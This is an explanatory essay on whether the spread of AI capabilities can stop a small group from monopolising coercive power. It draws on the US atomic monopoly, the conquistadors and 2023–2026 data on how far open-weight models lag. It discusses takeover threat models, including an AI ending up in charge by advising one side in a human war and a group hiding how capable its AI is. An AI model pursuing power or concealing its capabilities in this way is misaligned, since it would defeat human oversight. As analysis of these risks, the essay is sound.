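# Will AI capabilities spread fast enough to stop a small group from monopolising coercive power?

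## What it would take for a small group to monopolise force

A handful of companies build frontier artificial intelligence (AI), meaning the most capable models at a given date. Many researchers and executives think it plausible that AI will surpass human experts within five or ten years, including at hacking, weapons design and military planning. These skills add to coercive power, which is the ability to compel others by force or the threat of it, including through cyberattack and surveillance. If one group alone had them for long enough, it might gain force that nobody could resist, but if several rivals had them at about the same time, each could use its own AI to guard against the others. Which outcome is more likely depends on how fast AI capabilities spread and how fast a leader can turn a lead into force.

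In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider how a few people might seize a state using AI systems that surpass the top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence. They argue that if everyone had access to these capabilities, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because different actors could keep each other in check. The danger comes from exclusive access. They expect access to narrow because training costs are rising, governments may merge the leading projects into one, and the first project to automate its own research may outrun the rest. Executives could also keep their project's strongest systems for themselves.

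Two groups can hold the same model and still have very unequal capabilities, which can make it harder for them to check each other.

### What has to spread

A model's weights are the numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Frontier developers mostly keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, so they can refuse a customer or remove a capability. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights instead. Anyone can then download and modify the model, and the developer cannot take it back.

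Compute, meaning chips and the electricity to power them, is needed both to train a model and to run it. Training produces the weights, and it is a large expense before the model has done any useful work. The compute available for running the model then determines how many copies can work at once and how fast. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of an expert-level system, provided each copy needs no more computation than a human brain. A militia that downloads the same weights onto ten rented machines would have the same model but a tiny fraction of the labour. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that when everyone has the same algorithms or source code, developers still differ mainly in computation and data. According to Stead and Hobbs in *Defining Extreme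 AI-driven Power Concentration*, three companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute.

Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first holder to others. It can happen through published research, staff who change employer, stolen weights or independent rediscovery. Commoditisation is the extreme of diffusion, where many suppliers offer a capability at close to the cost of providing it. The risk of a monopoly may end before then, once two or three groups hold the capability. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) remarks that any of the great powers of 1910 could have taken over all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not stopped it. Only a few countries had modern navies then, but that was enough to prevent a monopoly.

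In the same case, the great powers checked one another while carving up much of the rest of the world between them. A balance among a few equal rivals can therefore prevent a monopoly without protecting everyone else, and the rivals could still strike a bargain at the others' expense.

### Countries, projects and people

The most extreme monopoly of force is usually called a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom introduced the term in the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on AI that far exceeds human ability. It means technological and other advantages great enough to let their holder achieve complete world domination. Katja Grace (2014) writes in *Superintelligence 7*, her summary of the chapter, that a project gains this advantage if its lead over the next project is large enough. Faster progress widens the lead, which also depends on the diffusion of ideas and other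 factors. Bostrom uses a separate term, singleton, for a world with one decision-making agency at the top, because a group with a decisive strategic advantage might choose not to use it to create one.

Very capable AI does not by itself give anyone this advantage. Grace notes that AI could outperform the rest of humanity combined and still leave no one dominant, if different parties controlled different copies. The advantage also depends on its holder's situation. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 but might achieve little today. Domination may also require far more than the power to destroy.

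But a small group could do great harm without dominating the world. A monopoly could form at three levels: one country could dominate the others, one company or project could outstrip its rivals, or a few people could gain sole command of the AI inside a company or state.

The spread of AI capabilities among countries need not prevent a concentration of power within them, or vice versa. If a Chinese developer matches an American one, the United States can no longer count on AI to dominate China, but an American president with personal command of an automated army has just as much power at home. Five American companies with equally good models may limit one another's power while their country remains far more powerful than every country that has no such company. According to the Forethought paper, a coup is much more likely where a single project leads, but the risk is still serious with several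 comparable companies, because executives or senior officials could exploit the positions they already have. Bostrom's chapter also distinguishes the number of people who work on a project from the number who control it, which matters because a large workforce is little safeguard if only a few people have control.

If AI had given one country extreme dominance abroad, the leaders of a coup there could also gain power well beyond its borders. The path might be long. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that no single institution today makes all the important decisions, and that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income.

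### Conversion time against lag

To turn an AI lead into force, a group has to break into networks, build or capture weapons, or replace the people who carry them. The time this takes is the conversion time. Meanwhile, others are catching up. The lag is the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching the same level. A monopoly forms only if the conversion time is shorter than the lag before others have enough capability to resist, and nothing else stops the leader.

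Suppose a company reaches a certain level of hacking and planning ability four months before two rivals do. Assume for now that the rivals can resist as soon as they reach that level. If the company needs three months to turn its ability into force, it finishes a month before the rivals can resist. If it needs three years, the rivals will have had the ability for two years and eight months by the time it is ready.

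The three-year case is less reassuring than it looks, because the leading company keeps improving its AI. On 1 May its rivals have the capabilities it had in January, but by then it has better ones. With a steady four-month lag, the capability gap (the difference between leader and follower on the same day) can be small or enormous, depending on how fast the frontier advances, and automated AI research could speed up that advance a great deal. The conclusion therefore depends as much on the assumption about when the rivals can resist as on the dates.

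The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The polarity problem*, put a close relative of this condition into a formula. Their draft concerns rival AI agents rather than rival groups of people, but the arithmetic carries over. The leader wins outright if

attack time < lag + defence time,

where attack time is what the leader needs to plan and carry out an attack, and defence time is what the follower needs to put up a defence once it has the ability. The time that each side spends developing its AI drops out, because the model assumes that it is the same for both.

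Suppose the two rivals need a further two months to turn their new ability into working defences. This defence time extends the company's window to 1 July, so a conversion that takes five months succeeds although the lag is only four. In the paper's illustration, an average lag of 60 units of time, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3 make a single winner almost certain. With an average lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and the same defence time, the chance falls to about 0.3 per cent. These values are illustrative, not estimates of the true ones. The paper also shows that each additional rival makes a monopoly harder, since the leader must meet the inequality against each rival and divide its resources between the attacks.

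How much capability a country needs to resist depends on whether attack or defence is easier. Where defence is easier, a country can resist with well short of parity. If its AI is a year behind, it may still find and fix most of the flaws in its own software, and if it has nuclear weapons, it can deter an attacker whose army it could not beat. Where attack is easier, even parity may not be enough. Suppose a network has a hundred undiscovered flaws, and attacker and defender each find one at random. The chance that they have found the same flaw is one in a hundred, so the attacker almost always gets in, although the two are equally skilled. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use similar reasoning, together with earlier work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, to suggest that cyber conflict favours attack when both sides invest little. The balance may shift towards defence once defenders invest enough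 to find most of the flaws. A follower could therefore reach the leader's level and remain open to attack for months afterwards.

Conversion time varies at least as much. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state that pioneers a breakthrough can still fall behind if it fails to integrate the new capability into its operations. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) draws on Jeffrey Ding and Dafoe for the view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. If they are right, conversion depends on factories, which take years to build. A group could avoid that delay if it hacked into weapons others had already built, or if it needed to overpower only one government.

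The lag is not a constant either. A model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) has the follower closing the gap partly by its own research and partly by diffusion. Its catch-up time is

$$T = \frac{\ln(1 + \delta G/a)}{\delta},$$

where *G* is the initial capability gap, *a* the speed of the follower's own research and *δ* the rate of diffusion. As the gap shrinks there is less left to copy, so drawing level with a leader that stands still takes longer than the leader's head start would suggest. One worked case pairs a head start of six months with a catch-up time of twelve. Halving diffusion then adds 2.9 months, and halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3. By the same logic, a leader that stops publishing and guards its weights better buys itself time for conversion.

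The remaining condition is that nothing else stops the leader. Soldiers or employees may refuse to take part, and rivals may act before they have caught up. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the forecast by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that states would launch cyberattacks on a rival's AI data centres, or even bomb the computing and energy infrastructure behind them, rather than let that rival build superintelligence alone. This kind of deterrence doesn't depend on AI capabilities spreading, because the weapons already exist. But rivals would have to notice in time, and the Forethought authors think a small group might be able to hide how good its AI had become.

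### The main answers

Some writers expect capabilities to spread before any leader can exploit them. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in a guest contribution to Grace's post, argues that new technologies usually spread until at most a handful of competing factions remain, and that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that the United States has gained no durable lead in capability over China, despite having about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure and drawing $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 against China's $9.3 billion.

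Others think that if a leader improves fast enough, its rivals will be unable to catch up. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The free world must prevail*, part of Situational Awareness, that those who have superintelligence will completely dominate those who do not. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as saying that a lead of mere months could be decisive. Kokotajlo is more cautious. He thinks there is at least a 30 per cent chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, even if progress is continuous and only 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution.

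People who fear coups above all see the spread of AI capabilities between companies or countries as largely irrelevant, because the threat comes from those who already run an institution and could staff it with AI loyal to themselves. Researchers at Forethought share much of this worry, but they also urge developers to give several independent parties access to their strongest systems.

Some also see the spread of AI capabilities as a danger in itself. When Elon Musk and Sam Altman announced OpenAI in 2015, Musk said in an interview that having many AIs was probably good, a view that the Future of Life Institute's *Should AI be open* questions. AI Safety Book's *What is an AI singleton?* says that open models raise the risk of misuse by the public, while tight control raises the risk of misuse by those in control. Bostrom gives the example of a microorganism that is cheap to engineer and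 ruinously expensive to defend against. If many independent actors have the technology, he expects somebody to release such an organism eventually, whether by accident, in war or in a blackmail attempt.

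## Earlier weapons leads: the atomic bomb and the Spanish conquests

The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for just over four years, from its first test on 16 July 1945 to the Soviet Union's on 29 August 1949, yet it did not take control of the world. Four centuries earlier, a few hundred Spaniards had brought down the two largest empires in the Americas with a far smaller technical advantage.

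### A shorter lag than expected

Most American officials expected the monopoly to last much longer. The historian Michael Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects forecasts that run from two years to never. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime Manhattan Project to build the bomb, gave three estimates in three months of 1945, first about ten years, then five to twenty, then fifteen to twenty. Physicists tended to guess lower. Leo Szilard told Congress that the monopoly might last six years, and Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated in 1946 that other countries would need about five years to build a bomb. President Truman thought the Soviet Union would never match the American achievement, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*.

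The CIA's forecasts of the first Soviet atomic bomb got worse with time. According to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), its analysts estimated in 1946 that the Soviet Union would have a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they had settled on mid-1953 as the most probable date, and they repeated that estimate five days before the Soviet test. They repeated it again in September 1949, three days before Truman announced the test, according to the National Security Archive.

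Much of the error came from believing that the Soviet Union could not get enough uranium. Groves knew, as few others did, that a trust under his control held 97 per cent of the world's known supply. The shortage did hold the Soviet project back, but Gordin argues that Groves had not accounted for Stalin's power to send prospectors across Central Asia, strip Eastern Europe of its factories and ignore the needs of Soviet civilians. Uranium also turned out to be fairly plentiful once people looked for it.

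Steury describes a clue that the CIA discounted. A German plant at Bitterfeld was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the United States produced only 3 to 5 tons a year. The only use for so much pure calcium was to extract uranium metal, and the shipments were enough for up to 60 tons of metal a month. The analysts instead trusted pre-war geological surveys and concluded that the Soviet Union lacked the ore for such a programme.

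Spies shortened the lag too. The Soviet Union had several well-placed agents inside the Manhattan Project, and its first device may have been very similar to the Nagasaki bomb, according to the Lyncean Group. Historians often estimate that spying saved a year or two, but this is a guess. A stolen design did not supply uranium, and the Soviet project had other help. Steury mentions German scientists, information that the Americans published after the war, and the certainty that a bomb could work, which everyone had after Hiroshima.

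### Why the monopoly did not become world control

The American lead was smaller than it looked. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives the official count of American bombs. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher numbers, which match those in CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*. The Soviet figures below also come from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles*.

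| Year | American bombs, official count | American bombs, higher count | Soviet bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 | 5 |

On the official figures, the 50 American bombs of 1948 had a combined yield of 1.25 megatons, about the same as one average American weapon of 1955. Few were ready to use. In early 1947 the United States probably had the parts for seven bombs and had not fully assembled any of them. It was also short of aircraft. A military history wiki on Fandom lists 46 B-29 bombers of the version that could carry the bomb, and 19 more later. They could not fly from the United States to Moscow and back, so they needed bases abroad.

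Very few people knew how small the stockpile was. In a 1949 speech, Senator Brien McMahon complained that the public could not tell whether the country had five bombs or five hundred (Federation of American Scientists, *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010).

Commenters on Katja Grace's post on decisive strategic advantage disagreed about whether the United States could still have conquered the world by force. Joshua Fox suggested that it could have bombed Soviet cities in the first year and kept replacing its bombs while the enemy was off balance. Lumifer replied that the Soviet Union had already lost much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and had recovered. Losing a few more cities might only have prompted Stalin to overrun the rest of Europe. Lumifer's view fits the stockpile figures better, because nine bombs could have destroyed several cities but not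 an army of millions spread across half a continent.

However, a shortage of bombs does not explain why the United States did not try to take control of the world after 1949. In 1950 it had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union had about five. On CNDP's figures, the Soviet stockpile did not pass the American total of 1949 until 1956, so the Soviet Union was between six and seven years behind on the stockpile, compared with four years on the first test. If world control required a few hundred bombs, the Americans had their best chance just after they lost the monopoly. They did not take it, which suggests that the Soviet army and political refusal at home mattered at least as much as the number of bombs.

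The American government at first offered to give up its atomic monopoly, on conditions. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan at the United Nations for an independent international authority to own or control all the world's atomic resources, including the American arsenal. The Soviet Union objected to the verification measures. It also wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, but they would give them up only once the controls were working, and the talks reached deadlock. Soviet leaders had some reason for suspicion, because if the scheme had later collapsed, American scientists would still have known how to build a bomb and Soviet scientists might not have.

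A minority wanted to use the lead while it lasted. In the late 1940s the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control. In August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, called publicly for a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the government disowned his speech. The Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, head of its Air War College, after he told a reporter that he was ready to bomb Soviet atomic sites. Truman then rejected preventive war in a national broadcast.

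Soviet leaders took the danger of attack seriously. In November 1947, almost two years before the first Soviet test, the foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov hinted that the secret of the bomb was no longer a secret. Gordin thinks it suited the Soviet Union to claim a bomb it did not have, because this might deter an American strike. Once it had tested a real one, it kept quiet because it feared provoking an attack before it had built a stockpile. A follower that can bluff in this way can make the leader hesitate even before catching up.

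A country held the monopoly, and Grace doubts that any small group within it could have used the bomb to dominate the world. But for a time after the war, few laws governed the programme. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) reports that in January 1946 Groves wrote that he would stop waiting for Congress and make long-range plans himself, although this would limit the choices of whoever took over. Time's *World War III Preview* reported that the chemist Harold Urey feared an atomic arms race would bring military dictatorship to the United States long before any bombs fell. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave control of the programme to a civilian commission.

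### Why the bomb never became a commodity

Nine countries have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Many more could have built them. In 1946 Bethe and Seitz considered Russia, France, China, Argentina, Sweden and Switzerland as countries that might make a bomb, and only the first three ever did.

Knowledge of the physics spread, but a bomb also needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is fissile. A bomb-maker has to separate that part from the rest in an enrichment plant, or make plutonium in a reactor and extract it from the spent fuel. Either route takes a large industry that is expensive to build and difficult to hide. The Manhattan Project took about three and a half years, and Gordin points out that no country has built a bomb faster since, although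 every later programme knew that a bomb was possible.

This bottleneck gave governments something to control. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let international inspectors account for their nuclear material. After India tested a device in 1974, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sales of equipment for making fissile material. These controls have gaps, since India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and North Korea announced its withdrawal before testing a bomb. Countries' own choices also limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Many relied on American protection instead of building their own, Sweden abandoned its programme, and South Africa dismantled the bombs it had made.

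### Conquest with a small lead

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo offers the Spanish conquests as evidence that a small group could take over the world without becoming stronger than everyone else combined. Hernán Cortés set out against the Aztec empire in 1519, and Francisco Pizarro against the Inca empire about a decade later. Kokotajlo also cites the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized key ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers.

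None of the three had an overwhelming weapon. Spanish guns took about two minutes to reload, so the Spanish fought mostly with swords. Many of Cortés's men swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Their enemies nearly wiped them out several times. Kokotajlo thinks that technology was necessary but that the conquerors also won by diplomacy. A conqueror can start small, defeat one rival, recruit allies from the defeated and use them against the next. Pizarro captured the Inca emperor at a meeting, which the emperor's side had not thought he would dare to do.

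One objection is that the Spaniards did not win these wars on their own. Kokotajlo himself puts native allies at 98 per cent of Cortés's army. Many of the region's peoples were already enemies, and some, like the Tlaxcalans, used the Spaniards against the Aztecs. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could work the same way, advising one side in a human war and still ending up in charge. This is a fair answer to anyone who imagines a few hundred people fighting millions, but it makes success depend on divisions among the victims and on how badly the allies misjudge the newcomers.

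Private companies can exploit such divisions too. Before the battle of Plassey in 1757, Robert Clive of the East India Company won over Mir Jafar, who commanded the army of Bengal's ruler. The company later gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

The second objection is that smallpox and other infections from Europe killed vast numbers of people in the Americas. Kokotajlo answers that disease did not help the Portuguese in Asia, and that even if it had cut the American empires' strength by 90 per cent, the Spaniards would still have been hugely outmatched. His critics think this understates the damage, because a society that loses most of its people may also lose its chain of command, and its power to resist could then fall by far more than 90 per cent. Kokotajlo at first conceded that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but withdrew the concession after reading three histories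 of the conquests.

Another risk is considering only the conquests that succeeded. When someone asked Kokotajlo about conquistadors who had failed, he guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He added that the region had no other empires of that size for them to attack.

The conquests also fit the comparison of conversion time with lag. The Aztec capital fell in 1521, two years after Cortés landed, and the Aztecs could not have bred horses or learned to make steel in that time. Later Inca forces had grown used to cavalry and did better in open battle, but by then they were much weaker. Japan, which faced Western powers with superior weapons in the 1850s, had time to modernise its army and economy and escaped conquest. The Aztecs and Incas also lacked warning, because they had no experience of Europeans. A small group with advanced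 AI would have a harder task if governments were already watching it.

### Adoption capacity and AI

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2018) uses his adoption-capacity theory to ask how fast military AI will spread. According to the theory, an innovation spreads more slowly if it is expensive or requires armed forces to reorganise. The expense depends on the unit cost of the hardware and on whether the technology has commercial uses. The need to reorganise depends on whether the innovation changes what a force sees as its main task or threatens its leaders.

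Aircraft carriers are difficult to adopt on both counts. Britain invented them in 1918, but its navy was devoted to battleships and at first used carrier aircraft mainly as spotters for those ships. The American and Japanese navies saw that a carrier could be a mobile airfield. The Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed. Railways spread quickly because businesses wanted to move goods, so no country could keep a military advantage in them for long. The bomb was expensive and had no commercial market, so its slow spread fits the financial half of the theory. Horowitz calls nuclear weapons a possible exception to his wider claim that how an army uses a technology matters more than the technology itself.

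He mostly limits his argument about AI to narrow systems, which do one kind of task. If the military versions stay close to commercial products, he expects them to spread fast and the first mover's advantage to shrink. For example, image-recognition software that sorts holiday photographs can also help analyse drone footage. If the most important military uses have no civilian counterpart, as may be true of software that coordinates a whole battle, he expects slower spread and a longer lead. In both cases, if training is too expensive for companies in most countries, those countries will get the technology only through trade, agreements or espionage. But once someone has trained a system, others can copy it as software, and running one copy takes far less computing power than training it.

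Even equal equipment may not produce a balance of power. In 1940 Germany, Britain and France all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, but Germany had found a better way to combine them, and France fell. A rival that obtains the leader's AI could similarly fail to reorganise in time to resist. The leader can also be slow to reorganise. Horowitz warns that dominant armed forces often struggle most with disruptive change, because it is hard to argue for reform in an organisation that believes it is already ahead.

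He also doubted that one country would gain a large enough lead in general AI to secure its position before others caught up. But he placed general AI outside the scope of his paper and gave little argument for this view, so it carries less weight than his analysis of narrow systems.

Businesses drive AI development today, which on Horowitz's theory should speed its spread. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, contrasts this with nuclear physics, which developed mainly through public funding. But he warns that countries behind the leaders may never catch up if frontier models continue to need huge amounts of computing power, energy and capital, and can be used to improve themselves.

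In June 2023, less than seven months after ChatGPT's release, the defence analyst Paul Scharre described a similar uncertainty in Foreign Policy's *AI's Gatekeepers Aren't Prepared for What's Coming*. He wrote that AI had until recently spread rapidly, with open-source models available to anyone online, but that the shift to large models was concentrating power in the technology companies that could afford the hardware to train them. The global balance of power, he argued, would depend on whether AI stayed in a few hands, as nuclear weapons had, or spread as widely as smartphones. At the time, it was still unclear how closely open models would follow the most advanced ones.

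His comparison with nuclear weapons depends largely on treating advanced chips as the fissile material of AI. Both are scarce physical goods that only a large, specialised industry can make, so governments can try to restrict them, as the United States already does with chips. Segal reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of the computing power in groups of AI chips, and China had 15 per cent. Groves's 97 per cent of known uranium was a larger share, but the American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted only four years.

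The analogy fails once a model has been trained. Every nuclear bomb needs its own fissile material, so a country with enough for one bomb cannot build a hundred. A model's weights don't contain the chips used to train it, and anyone who obtains the weights can copy them at almost no cost. Chips also have a vast civilian market, which makes them harder to track than weapons-grade uranium. A thief with the design of the Nagasaki bomb still needed plutonium to build one, but anyone who steals a model's weights can rent the chips to run at least a few copies.

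## How long AI leads have lasted since 2023

OpenAI's GPT-4 was the most capable public model for almost a year after its release in March 2023. By June 2026, no later model had held the top position for even a hundred days. Open-weight models have mostly trailed the best closed models by two to ten months, depending largely on which tests are used. Even ten months is much shorter than the four-year American atomic monopoly, but it could be enough for a group that can turn AI into force quickly.

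### Lag and gap

A follower's lag is the time between the first day a leading model scored at least as high as the follower's model did at release and the day the follower's model came out. The capability gap is the difference between the leader's and the follower's best scores on a single day.

Both calculations need a common scale. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines more than 50 benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions and tasks. A commentator, scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains how it works. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D*, which is the capability a model needs to score 50 per cent, and a slope *a*, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. A model of capability *C* then has an expected score of

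$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}.$$

Epoch chooses the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the known results. This lets Epoch place two models on the same scale even if they took different tests.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with an ECI score of 151.6, on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the first model to reach that level, on 18 November 2025, so the lag was 153 days, or about five months. The leading model on 20 April was GPT-5.4 Pro with 157.7, a gap of 6.1 points. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. This widened the gap to 7.8 points, while the lag had grown by only three days.

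If the frontier rose at a steady rate, the gap would equal that rate multiplied by the lag. From January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months and an average gap of eight points (90 per cent confidence interval 7 to 11), which suggests that the frontier was rising by two points a month. But GPT-5.5 scored about eight points higher than GPT-5 and came out eight and a half months later, a rate closer to one point a month.

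Part of the explanation is that the frontier moves in steps. The best score stayed at about 150.5 from 7 October 2025 until 18 November, when it jumped to 153.5. Kimi K2.6 scored between the two, so its lag starts only on the day of the jump. A smooth line through the leaders' scores would have reached K2.6's score earlier and given a longer lag. For Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3, scaling01 estimates a lag on ECI of 4.4 months from the next model above it, 5.3 months from the next model below it and 6.1 months from fitted trend lines.

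Epoch's method also shortens the measured lag. For every day in the period, it takes the best open-weight model so far and finds the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. It recalculates the scores on many random resamples of the benchmark results and counts the open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of them. If the open model must instead have the higher central score, the average lag rises from four months to six. Four months is therefore the time until a follower has plausibly caught up, and a country that relied on the follower's model for its defence would be wiser to plan on six.

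### The lag from Llama to Kimi

Epoch earlier estimated an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. The rise to four months is small, and the two averages give no reason to expect that open-weight developers will soon close the gap or drop out of the competition.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka used a different scale, the Progress Index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. He measured each open-weight model's lag as the time between the day a public closed model first matched its score and the day its weights became public.

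| Open-weight model | Developer | Released | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 days |

On 4 November, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, based on its matching Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, though neither model had changed. A lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better, so a launch-day figure makes the follower look closer than it usually is. On 3 December the capability gap was 31 points, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 337. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323, a level that a closed model had reached 177 days earlier.

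Other researchers see a clear downward trend in the lag. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the developer yaroslavvb (2026), uses a third scale, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. On this scale, the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. It fell to 2.2 months with DeepSeek V4 Pro and was 3.4 months with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, in June 2026.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis divide the period into three eras, each with its own benchmarks. In their account, a closed developer takes the lead at the start of each era by making an advance, and the others then work out how it was done. OpenAI's o1-preview opened the era of reasoning models in September 2024, and an open-weight model matched it after 8.5 months. Claude Opus 4.5 opened the era of agents, which carry out multi-step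 tasks on a computer, and Kimi K2.6 passed it after 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that open developers catch up in each new era in half the time they took in the one before.

Three eras are little evidence for such a rule, and the result depends on which model marks the start of an era. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on their own agent benchmarks, and that an open-weight model took six months to pass GPT-5.2. By that measure, the time to catch up fell from eight and a half months to six, well short of a halving. They also measure how long it takes to catch up with the first model of each era, but the leaders release better models in the meantime.

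American government testers have reported much longer lags. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models, close to the level of GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. DeepSeek had claimed rough parity with much newer American models. CAISI tested cybersecurity, software, mathematics, natural science and abstract reasoning, and DeepSeek nearly matched the best American models only in mathematics. CAISI concluded that China was losing ground. The Decoder suspects the agency of having a political agenda and points out that the gap on the Intelligence Index had stayed roughly constant.

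In a later assessment, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Cloutier and colleagues got the same six months from a separate set of tests, so politics is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The UK's AI Security Institute put Chinese models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. For a single model, the choice of test can matter more than two years of supposed trend:

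| Model | Lag on the Intelligence Index | Lag on other measures |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.2 months (yaroslavvb) | about 8 months (The Decoder, citing CAISI) |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months (yaroslavvb) | about 6 months (CAISI) |
| Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months (scaling01) | about 3 months (Raschka); 4.4 to 5.3 months on ECI (scaling01) |

Chinese models have lagged American ones by longer than open models have lagged closed ones. Epoch AI finds that the Chinese lag has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. It is longer partly because some of the best early open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, were American. If an American leader had needed a year to turn AI into coercive power, Chinese rivals would usually have matched its starting capability before it finished, but not when the lag was 14 months.

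Reports that the gap was growing again appeared in late November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimated that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind if American developers' defences against distillation (training one model on another's outputs) slowed them further. The article gives no source for the nine-month figure. It took its starting point, a lag of three to six months, from a September report by Mozilla. Tom's Hardware had earlier given that lag as four months in the headline *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

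It also cites an Epoch AI comparison that put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. This is weak evidence for a nine-month lag, because GLM-5.3 dates from August and was no longer the best Chinese model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released later, was about three months behind on Raschka's index.

A nine-month lag is still possible if the next Chinese models are late. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reported that Z.ai had missed its November date for GLM-5.5 and might not release it until 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations thought Kimi K4 could slip to the middle of that year. If Kimi K3.1 Pro were still the best open-weight model on 1 July 2027, its lag on Raschka's measure would be ten months, but every other open-weight developer would also have to fail to beat it for eight months.

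### A forecast that open models would catch up by December 2026

In June 2026 Dborin (2026), a founder of the AI company Doubleword, plotted the open-weight lag on the Intelligence Index in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and when he extended a line of best fit, it reached zero on about 3 December 2026.

Dborin did not trust the result, despite his title. He repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks and indices from Artificial Analysis and found that the average lag stayed almost flat, at just under five months. The lag fell from 15 months to one or two on the coding index but grew moderately on most of the others.

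This helps to explain why open-weight models do so well on the Intelligence Index. By scaling01's count, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of the index's weighting. Open-weight developers made their largest gains in coding, so an index that gives coding a lot of weight shows them catching up when a broader average does not.

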